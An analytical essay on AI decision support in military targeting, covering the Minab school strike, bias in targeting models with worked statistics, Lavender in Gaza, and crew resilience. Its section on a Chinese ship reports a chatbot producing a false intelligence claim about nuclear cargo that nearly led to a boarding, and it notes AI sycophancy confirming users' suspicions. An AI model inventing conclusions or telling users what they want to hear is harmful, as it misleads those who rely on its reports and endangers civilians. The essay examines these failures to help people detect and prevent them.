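On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg investigated how the school became a target and reported that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

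Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. The most detailed official Iranian count comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who in early April put the toll at 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Some Iranian figures are higher. The Iranian Red Crescent reported 175 deaths, which Reuters had not independently confirmed (*Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence*, 2026), and state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

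Little of what is known about the causes is official. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and has not released its report. Its advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while a Pentagon official said the work was still going on. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) noted that the United States had still not acknowledged the strike in late November. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has come closest to acknowledging it, testifying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

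The main public finding by an official body is from the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran. In September, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence".

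All other inside information about the targeting process comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts are detailed and largely consistent, but many news stories repeat the same Bloomberg investigation. Counting each story as separate confirmation would be the same mistake as counting the copied database entry three times.

#### What the records contained

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils, and Reuters found the school in a local business listing. The American database still classified the site as an IRGC facility.

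At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were already 10 or 20 years old.

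The age of the satellite images may not fully explain why targeting officials failed to identify the Iranian school. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the officials used images that were seven years old and did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and probably the pitch, since commercial pictures had captured both by then. The image may have been older or coarser than the report suggests, or the people who looked at it may not have recognised a school. A newer image would solve the first problem, but people might still not recognise a school in it.

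A record can also correctly identify a base but misstate where it ends. Cooper called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026). Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring compound were the only places hit within 5 km between 28 February and 2 March, which suggests that planners chose them individually. An officer who asked whether the IRGC still used the compound would have been correctly told that it did, but would have learned nothing about the school.

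#### The first day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. Central Command gave high priority to the IRGC's naval branch. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and that Maven included it in the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to need hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven much of the work took minutes.

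The proposal then passed through several human reviews, which normally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the classification stayed high at every stage. If all of these people relied on the same record, their agreement added no evidence to it. It may have made later reviewers more confident, because they could see that several colleagues had already approved the target. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Cooper's assurance in March that "the final decision is always made by a human", which may well have been true of this strike.

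An outside check might have caught the problem. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut sharply, did not review the site.

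The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. An officer who believed this would take the absence of a warning to mean that the data were current. This is an error of omission, a kind that the cadet experiments did not test.

CNN's sources, however, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts that old information needed checking, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). One source said, "It was obviously old info."

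The two accounts are compatible if the people who developed the targets saw the alerts and the people who used Maven later did not. Both could also be partly wrong. The remedy depends on whether people saw the warnings. Staff who never saw a warning need one, but a second warning might not have stopped commanders who overrode the first.

The alerts may also have been too common to help. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. If most of 1,000 records carried the same alert, it would not have made the school's record stand out. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and fixed sites last. This made sense for protecting American forces, but a fixed site can stay on a list for a decade, and people can build a school there in that time.

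Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as acting under attack. The planners would answer that they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and that a slower start would have led to American deaths. That argument justifies speed against launchers and command posts, but it is weaker for a building whose record nobody had updated, unless the building was essential to the plan, and no published account suggests that it was.

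### Did the AI fail?

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand the tools differently from how the contract describes them.

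Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign also blame people rather than AI for the school strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once oversaw Project Maven, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

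The evidence supports this view about the origin of the error. The classification was wrong long before Maven processed it, and staff working from paper files could have copied the same error. No public account establishes what an AI model contributed to the choice of this building. Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, but that does not show whether it had any part in listing the school.

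The AI may have made a difference even if the software worked as intended. Such software can let a staff approve so many targets that nobody looks up the older ones, and it can mislead users about what has been checked. Without Maven, Central Command might have attacked fewer places on the first day, and the school might or might not have been among them. The unreleased report may contain the evidence to settle this, such as what each reviewer saw and for how long.

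A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that if a force uses AI decision support to choose targets, its duty to verify them includes taking precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. That standard would not be met if the supplier disclaimed responsibility for the data and the users assumed that the supplier had dealt with it.

### What has changed since Minab

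Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Staff use more open-source information about civilian activity, and there are stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

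These changes address the right problem. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. But how many they have caught or missed is not public, so outsiders can't estimate how many schools or clinics might still be on a list under an old label.

Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If a reviewer discovers through Maven that a barracks has become a clinic, somebody still has to change the original record. Otherwise, other systems that draw on the database will still have the old label. The 2019 observation failed to reach the target database for much the same reason.

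Congress may force the Pentagon to disclose more of the evidence. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and some allies.

### A Chinese ship

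The error at Minab was an old human judgement, but in another incident during the same war, a chatbot introduced a new error. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military in the spring. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

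An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used AI to prepare it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the boarding did not go ahead.

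One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. Neither the Pentagon nor the regional command that supplied the intelligence on the ship's manifest has commented publicly. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that it is also unclear how the officials found the mistake. They may have gone back to the manifest, asked the analyst or noticed something odd in the text. It would be useful to know which, because only the first is a check that other staffs could adopt routinely.

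The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. An answer in a chat window is recognizably a chatbot's, and most officers would want to know what it was based on before sending anyone to board a ship. Once the answer was in the standard form, its appearance no longer reminded them that it came from a chatbot.

Keating describes the incident as an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That might be true of the analyst, if the manifest contradicted the chatbot and the analyst ignored it. The description does not fit the officers who received the report without knowing that a machine had helped to write it. They trusted the report because of its format, and a course on the dangers of AI would not have protected them, because they had no reason to think the lessons applied.

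Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source. Different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and the government has no single standard for verifying what the tools produce, according to experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

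### Why only one error was caught

Someone had the right answer about the school seven years before the strike, but there was no way for it to reach the people who decided. In the ship case, the people who decided found out just in time how the claim had arisen.

Attention probably explains part of the difference. The ship was a single case with obvious consequences, whereas the school was one of more than 1,000 targets and looked like an ordinary military building. The ship report was also surprising. People are more likely to question a claim that a Chinese vessel is carrying nuclear components than a record that has gone unchanged for years, so an error that fits what they already believe tends to survive more reviews.

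There were also chances to stop in the case of the ship that a missile strike on a building does not offer. Aircraft can turn back, and a boarding party would have seen the cargo, though perhaps only after a clash.

These two cases do not show whether people usually catch the gravest errors. The ship incident became public only because people spoke to CNN. Other false reports may have led to operations without anyone finding out, and careful analysts have surely stopped many that nobody has written about.

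### Keeping the evidence attached

#### Dates and sources

A target list should show when someone last observed the site, as well as when someone last edited the record. The age shown for an assessment should be that of the oldest evidence essential to it, so an assessment written yesterday from a ten-year-old picture should be shown as ten years old. Reviewers also need to be able to open that evidence. If the source is unknown, the list should say "unknown", because people can easily read a blank as "no problem".

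Displaying a record's age will not be enough if commanders can dismiss it without effort. A stronger rule would keep a target with an old record off the list until someone has checked it again. The strike would then be delayed if nobody did the check, whereas it can proceed if nobody acts on an ordinary alert. If half of 1,000 targets had stale records and each check took 30 minutes, the work would occupy 25 analysts for ten hours. That would be a real burden on the eve of a war, but analysts can check fixed sites earlier. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a standing list of possible targets in Iran and should review such lists more often and more closely.

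When there is too little time to check everything, the order of checking matters. A staff could give priority to sites for which

chance that the record is wrong × harm if it is wrong ÷ hours needed to check

is highest. An old record of a building in a town would then rank well above a recent one of a radar in the desert, even if the radar is the greater military threat. The staff would still need to refresh the positions of mobile launchers, but for a different purpose, namely to hit them.

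#### Linked databases

If the analyst's tool had been linked to the target database, the 2019 observation could have reached the people planning strikes. They might still have overlooked it, as commanders reportedly did with the alerts, so the observation needs to trigger something, such as marking the classification as disputed until a named person resolves it. Links also spread mistakes. If one analyst wrongly reports that a barracks has closed, every connected system will receive the error, so each copy has to keep a pointer to the original so that it can be corrected too.

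#### Marking text written by AI

A label on the ship report might have led someone to question it earlier. But a general label such as "prepared with AI" will soon lose its value if it appears on nearly every document, and the Pentagon intends to make AI available to about 3 million military and civilian staff. Marking individual claims would help more. A reader of the ship report needed to know which statements came from the manifest, which from intercepted signals and which the chatbot had inferred by combining them. Such marks would have shown that the claim about nuclear components was an inference, whoever had made it. They also need to stay with the claims when the text is copied into another document, since the harm in this case came when the text changed form.

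#### Independent confirmation

A second source is independent only if it does not derive from the first. For the school, a current picture or the school's own website would have qualified. For the ship, a cargo specialist could have read the manifest without first seeing the chatbot's conclusion. A second chatbot working from the same intercepts would have been a poor check, because it might have made the same inference.

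Open sources also need careful reading. Reuters found that the Minab school was one of 59 in a network affiliated with the IRGC. If a search had returned this connection, a hurried analyst or a language model might have treated it as confirmation that the site was military. An enemy can also plant false information, for instance by listing a missile store as a school on a public map. A contradiction between sources is therefore a reason for a person to investigate, and the software should not settle it by deleting the target or ignoring the map.

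#### Flags for contradictions

Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. Such a check would probably have flagged the Minab school. But staff could come to treat a target without a flag as safe to strike, as some at Central Command reportedly did even before such flags existed.

In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong. Reviewers would ordinarily catch half of the errors, but they would catch 90 percent when a flag alerts them to a particular target.

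| | Wrong targets approved if reviewers still check the rest as before | Wrong targets approved if reviewers stop checking the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | 5 | Does not apply |
| Flags on 8 of the 10 errors | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Flags on 4 of the 10 errors | 3.4 | 6.4 |

With these numbers, if reviewers stop looking for errors that the system has not flagged, the flags have to catch at least 56 percent of the errors to make up for it. Below that, more wrong targets remain than with no flags at all. Weaker flags still help if reviewers keep looking. Nobody outside the programme knows which row describes the new version of Maven. Its users need to know, and they also need a plain statement of what it does not check, because before Minab some of them thought the system performed a function that its maker says it was never responsible for.

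## How bias enters and who can detect it

The old record at Minab misled staff about one building, whereas model bias repeats an error for the same kind of person or place, though each instance may look like ordinary bad luck. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, applies the term only to unintended and unfair inclinations. A model built to find one type of enemy tank is therefore not biased in this sense. Bias can cause harm when the system mistakes protected people or objects for targets, or when it fails to detect them.

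SIPRI drew on the literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. Its examples therefore explain how bias could arise, but not how often it does. No armed force appears to have published a targeting system's error rates by sex, age, ethnicity or disability.

### From the choice of problem to the next model

Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, distinguish three kinds of bias: preexisting bias, which comes from society; technical bias, which comes from design; and emergent bias, which arises in use. All three can affect the same system, and different people are in a position to notice each.

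Bias can begin before anyone collects data, with the choice of what the system should find. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly deploy targeting systems to generate as many high-value military targets as possible. If a staff orders a model that finds launchers but not one that finds clinics, the software's output will include reasons to strike but none to hold back. Tests of the launcher model cannot reveal this bias, because the model may find launchers perfectly.

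Bias can enter next through data collection. Bharat Patel, who worked on Project Maven, says in ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part* that much of the early data contained no relevant targets, so the models did badly in operations. For another project, his colleagues couldn't find the kind of thermal images they needed from tanks, so they built a recording box and put it next to the sensor. Developers notice missing targets because the model then fails at its main task, but they have less reason to notice missing civilians. In one of SIPRI's examples, the training images include nobody in a wheelchair, and the model fails to detect wheelchair users. In another, a model recognises light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones. The estimate of civilian harm may then omit people the model does not detect.

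Labels can lead a system to mistake a local custom for a threat. SIPRI describes a system that classifies men as fighters when they are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration, because its training data characterised the enemy as groups of young men with weapons. A labeller who grew up nearby might recognise a wedding, but five labellers who have never seen such a wedding might all choose "fighters". A manager who measures quality by how often labellers agree would then give their work the highest score.

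When enemy fighters wear no uniform, a camera cannot show who is a combatant, so developers choose a proxy, an indirect sign of combatant status. Sex and age are tempting proxies. SIPRI (2024) cites research on an older practice of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. The advocacy group Our Secure Future says that in Afghanistan any military-aged male counted as a military target, but its page gives no evidence for this broader claim.

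Even a proxy that fits most fighters can be wrong about most of the men it selects. In a hypothetical district, 200 of the 10,000 men of fighting age are fighters. If "travels at night with other men" describes 90 percent of the fighters and 10 percent of the rest, it selects 180 fighters and 980 other men. About 84 percent of the men selected are not fighters.

Proxies can also lead planners to undercount civilians. A planner who uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present may count a house with eight people and one phone as one person. SIPRI expects this error where people have limited access to phones. It would probably be largest for small children, the very old, and women in places where a man carries the family's only phone. Raised arms, SIPRI's example of a proxy for surrender, have a similar weakness because a person with an injured or missing arm cannot make the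 gesture.

The same threshold can affect groups unequally. Many models give each person or object a score, and a commander or developer decides how high a score must be to raise an alert. Suppose that civilians in two ethnic groups have scores with the same spread, but the second group's average is higher by about a third of that spread, perhaps because its members more often share phones with strangers. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of the first group will flag 10 percent of the second. If the commander lowers the threshold by half that spread to find more targets, the rates rise to about 13 and 22 percent. With 10,000 civilians in each group, lowering the threshold adds roughly 760 false alarms in the first group and 1,170 in the second.

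A model can also become biased without anyone changing it. Our Secure Future warns that armed forces reuse data from earlier conflicts in places where dress, age patterns and the roles of men and women differ. The population can also change during a war, which SIPRI calls data drift. More people may have disabilities after a year of fighting, and civilians may move at different times. If families begin to travel at night because drones attack by day, a model trained on data from the first month may classify them as fighters.

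Past operations then shape the next model. If two valleys hold the same number of launchers, and drones spend 60 hours over the northern valley and 40 over the southern one, they might find six launchers in the north and four in the south. Software that assigns next month's hours in proportion to past finds will assign 60 hours to the north again, and the new finds will seem to confirm the choice. Dividing the finds by the hours flown reveals the mistake, because the drones found one launcher for every ten hours in both valleys. Meanwhile, people in the north face more strikes and therefore more mistaken ones. Strike records can also bias the next model if staff record everyone killed as a fighter until someone proves otherwise, because the model will then learn from each mistake as if it were a confirmed success.

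### Asking a system to agree

The people who use these systems have their own biases. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, accept that human bias existed in armed forces before AI, but expect the speed, scale and opacity of AI to amplify it. A biased question from a user is enough to start this process, even if the system itself is unbiased.

Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, became US Central Command's first adviser on AI in April 2023, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). A Persian-language article from the Young Journalists Club (2026), an Iranian state outlet hostile to the US military, describes a hypothetical case that Moore gave in an interview. A service member is suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby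 may have a military connection. The service member asks an AI system for evidence of the connection instead of testing whether it exists. Within seconds, the system finds 15,000 apparent confirmations, but the house may still be the wrong target. The article adds that many of the 15,000 items could come from one source or from a chain of inferences that depend on each other.

The system in this example can produce a biased result without inventing anything, because the user has asked it to find what supports the suspicion and leave out the rest. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The result would be weak even if every item were true and independent, because the user has not asked how many similar items a search would find about an innocent house. It would be weaker still if the items shared sources.

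In a large enough database, a search for suspicious links might return thousands for 99 percent of military houses and 95 percent of civilian ones. That result would be 1.04 times as likely for a military house as for a civilian one, so a user who saw a 20 percent chance that a house was military should raise that estimate to only 20.7 percent. The user can check for this problem by running the same query on a few dozen houses chosen at random. If those searches also return thousands of links, the number is almost no evidence that the house is military. The user can also ask for evidence that the house is civilian, or give the question to an analyst who does not know which answer the user expects.

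Such queries can turn analysts' prejudice into a difference in how often each group is targeted. If analysts investigate the homes of one ethnic group twice as often as those of another, and the system supports nearly every suspicion, the first group will have about twice as many target folders for the same number of homes, even though the software treats both groups alike. An auditor who examined only the model would not detect this bias.

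In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) fears the same effect among national leaders, who may get their own assumptions back with the authority of objective analysis. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*, the US military knows that AI is prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but does not yet have sufficient fixes. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare and Its Implications for Behavioral Ethics* describes how confirmation bias can compound automation bias. Once soldiers have accepted a machine's judgement, they tend to interpret new information as support for it, so a late warning has less effect than the same warning would have had at the start.

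### What one operator can see

Suppose again that a model wrongly flags 5 percent of non-targets in one group and 10 percent in another. To detect this gap, a tester needs roughly the following number of checked non-targets in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false alarm rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent gap to 5 percent (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a gap of this size if it exists (the power). The result is about 430 for each group. The tester would expect about 22 false alarms in the first group and 43 in the second.

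An operator who handles 20 non-targets from each group in a shift would see, on average, one false alarm in the first group and two in the second. In 39 percent of shifts, the second group would by chance produce no more false alarms than the first. The records of 22 such shifts would contain enough cases to detect the difference, but no single operator is likely to remember them all, and the operators may never discuss what they saw with each other.

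Experience alone does not enable operators to detect bias. The false alarm rate is the share of all non-targets that the model flags, and many operators see only the flagged ones, so they cannot calculate it. Such an operator might notice that most false alarms involve one group, but could not tell whether the model wrongly flags that group at a higher rate or whether its members make up most of the people on camera. The operator may also not know who belongs to which group or which alerts were false.

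The number of cases needed to detect a gap depends heavily on its size. To distinguish rates of 5 and 6 percent, a tester needs about 8,100 non-targets per group. To distinguish 5 from 30 percent, a little over 30 per group may be enough, although the formula is rough for such small samples. Operators can therefore notice gross failures, but a gap between rates of 5 and 10 percent could affect thousands of people without any operator noticing it.

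Small groups are the hardest to protect. If a minority makes up one in eleven non-targets, the tester needs about 300 non-targets from the minority and 3,000 from the majority. Adding more majority cases barely helps, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the smaller group.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most contested example of these problems is Lavender, a system Israel has used to help identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its investigation was based on accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers.

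One of the magazine's sources objected that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained this way may learn to classify a rescue worker's communication patterns as those of a fighter. Other reported mistakes involved police, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. The number of people marked also changed with the threshold.

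Keating repeats the magazine's finding that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. That figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved wide use of the list. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would have 3,700 wrong entries. The figure is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so it doesn't measure how many of Gaza's civilians the system flagged in total or how many militants it missed.

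An average error rate of 10 percent can also hide large differences between groups. If one in seven marked people belonged to a group with an error rate of 40 percent, the rate for everyone else could be 5 percent. A check of 300 names might include only 30 from a smaller group, and three errors among them would be consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 26 percent. The reported rate also depends on what counts as an error. If the people who checked the names used the same loose definition as the developers, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification, and the true error rate would be higher than reported.

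The human check may have had a bias of its own. According to the magazine, officers used the 20-second checks mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women. If 20 of 100 wrongly marked people were women, such a check would remove those 20 and leave 80 errors, all affecting men.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack, and says that analysts must examine each target independently. It also says that legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise proposed targets in a "target room", and that only a commander can decide to use force. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports of decisions made within seconds.

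These versions differ most on the human check and much less on where bias could enter. A database that cross-references sources will still pass on a loose definition of "operative" if the records contain one. If the commanders' threshold mattered most, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, longer checks by junior officers might not have corrected it. An audit could settle the question by testing a random sample of entries against a strict definition of a combatant and separating errors by occupation and time spent on each check. Israel has published no such audit.

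### Who can find which errors

Bode (2024) argues in *Falling under the radar* that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, so technical solutions alone are not enough. For example, adding more pictures of weddings to the training data will not help if the people labelling them still mistake the guests for a militia. Detecting bias therefore takes several groups of people with different knowledge.

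| Who | What they can detect | What they need | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | Categories that do not fit the images | An "unsure" option and someone who reads their comments | People who never appear in the images |
| Local experts | Misread customs, dress, speech and land use | Access to labels and proxies before the system goes into use | Small differences in error rates |
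| Testers | Gaps in error rates between groups | Checked cases with each group recorded | Mistakes in the labels they use as the right answers |
| Auditors of outcomes | Harm that tests did not predict | Records of strikes, rejected nominations and later investigations | Harm that nobody investigated |
| Operators | Strange cases and sudden changes | A quick way to report and someone who combines the reports | Gaps spread thinly over many shifts |

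Labellers and local experts can prevent errors with the least effort, because they work before the model exists. A developer could give the same 200 images to labellers from the region and labellers from elsewhere, then study every image on which the two groups disagree. Some disagreements will be careless mistakes, but repeated disagreements over rifles at celebrations would reveal a problem that could not be found by measuring accuracy against the original labels. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, a speech at the United Nations, the campaigner Acheson (2025) stresses that only small groups of people write the algorithms. Local experts have biases too. One who belongs to one side of a local feud may describe the other side as fighters, so a developer should consult people from more than one community.

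Testers can measure disparities that nobody else sees if they separate the results by group. An overall false alarm rate of 5.5 percent looks good even when the rate is 5 percent for nine-tenths of the population and 10 percent for the rest. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of cases needed. Two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations, and testing each on 430 checked non-targets would require about 10,300 in total. Testers who compare many groups will also find some differences that arise only by chance. With ten independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40 percent, so testers should repeat a surprising result on new cases before acting on it.

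Records that link people in a war zone to their ethnicity or disability could also help an enemy, or a later government, persecute them. Testers can reduce this danger by using images of volunteers or old cases with the names removed, but such cases may resemble current operations less closely.

SIPRI thinks developers can't remove bias entirely, and recommends more representative data, tests for bias, limits on where and how forces use a system, and stricter verification of targets. When testers find a gap between groups, a force could also raise the threshold for the affected group. In the earlier example, this could cut the group's false alarm rate from 10 to 5 percent. But if real targets score two standard deviations above civilians of the same group, the share of targets detected in that group would fall from 76 to 64 percent. A force that can't accept this loss could keep the old threshold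 and require another source before it strikes anyone in that group. That takes more staff time, and staff would have to know who belongs to the group.

Auditors have a different problem, since strikes produce far more records than decisions not to strike. If they investigate only the sites a force has hit, they can estimate how many of the people flagged were civilians but will learn little about whom the system missed. For that, they also need a random sample of rejected nominations and of people who triggered no alert. They need staff as well, and by February 2026 only three of ten authorised posts for responsible AI in the Pentagon's central AI office were filled, according to a US Government Accountability Office report cited by the Young Journalists Club. Those posts cover more than bias, and the vacancies do not prove that any particular system went unchecked.

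Operators are the first to encounter changed conditions. Maven's recognition got worse with the weather, and soldiers were able to notice because the decline affected many images at once. An operator who sees three alerts on people with crutches in a week should report them even though three cases prove nothing, because a colleague on another shift may have seen four more. These reports help in deciding what to test, but they are a poor basis for estimating rates because people report what surprises them. An operator who already thinks that young men in one district are fighters will not be surprised by alerts about them, and so may not report them.

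### Does human review remove bias or hide it?

Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, expects engineers to solve many of AI's own faults but thinks that bad data will remain. He said in October 2026 that trained people are the best means of detecting it, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026). This claim is persuasive for errors that a person can check against separate knowledge. For example, the analyst who recognises a province's farm machinery can spot such an error without waiting for 430 cases.

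Critics reply that human approval can make a biased output look like a considered human judgement. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media about an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little information about why the machine had flagged the targets. Approval can also hide the bias from later investigators. If a database records only that an officer confirmed a target, the next model's developers may treat the confirmation as independent evidence.

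Human review can make every group safer while widening the relative gap between groups. If a model wrongly flags 5 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in both, the rates fall to 1 and 2 percent. The second group's rate is still twice the first's, but both groups are much safer. If reviewers know the first group well and catch 80 percent of its errors but only 40 percent of the second's, the rates fall to 1 and 6 percent. Both groups are still safer than without review, but the second group's rate is now six times the first's. Someone who looked only at total errors would see a success, while someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that review had made things worse. If reviewers approve everything, the rates stay at 5 and 10 percent, and the only change is that an officer is recorded as having approved each error.

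AI might also reduce human bias. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argued in 2021 that it could lower civilian casualties by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis in which misidentification caused about half of the US-inflicted civilian casualties examined in Afghanistan, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. The figure shows how much harm human error can do, but not whether the errors affected some groups more than others or whether a model would have avoided them.

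A model is easier to examine than a person, which is a stronger reason for optimism. Testers can run it on thousands of cases in a day, change one detail, such as a scarf, and see whether the answer changes. Anger and fatigue also do not shift its threshold, whereas more vengeful participants in the Israeli experiments reportedly approved more strikes. However, a model's bias can affect every unit that uses it on the same day, rather than only one analyst's work.

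A fair comparison would give analysts and the model the same checked cases and break down both sets of results by group. The less biased option could still put more civilians at risk overall. Suppose that analysts wrongly flag 4 percent of a majority and 12 percent of a minority, while the model wrongly flags 5 and 10 percent. The model is less biased, but if the majority makes up nine-tenths of the population, replacing the analysts with the model would raise the overall rate of wrong flags from 4.8 to 5.5 percent, even as the minority became safer.

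## How crews detect failure and recover from it

Tests on cases with verified answers show how often a model and its users make mistakes, but only under the test conditions. In war, the enemy tries to create different conditions. The outcome then depends on whether the crew notices a failure and what they can still do about it.

### Reliability and resilience

Reliability is how well a system avoids failure under stated conditions. Resilience also covers what happens after a failure. Suppose one targeting network runs for 1,000 hours between failures, but its crew has never practised a restart and needs 100 hours to get it working again. Another runs for only 100 hours between failures, but its crew restores it in one. The share of time for which each is available is

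running time between failures / (running time between failures + recovery time)

The first network is available 91 percent of the time, while the less reliable one is available 99 percent of the time. Even availability can be misleading, because an enemy who causes a failure will time it to do the most harm.

The safety researcher Hollnagel (2010) counts adjustments made before, during and after a disturbance as part of resilience, so people have to anticipate, monitor, respond and learn. A drone unit anticipates when it decides before take-off what its drones should do if they lose their link. The soldiers who noticed that Maven's recognition got worse in bad weather were monitoring. Patriot commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby, although that measure contributed to the next shootdown. The Soviet Union apparently learned from a false missile alarm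 in 1983, since it began to watch American missile fields from a second angle the following year.

Hollnagel's *Introduction to the RAG* (2010) points out that an organisation can be safe without being resilient. It may go a year without accidents only because nothing difficult happened.

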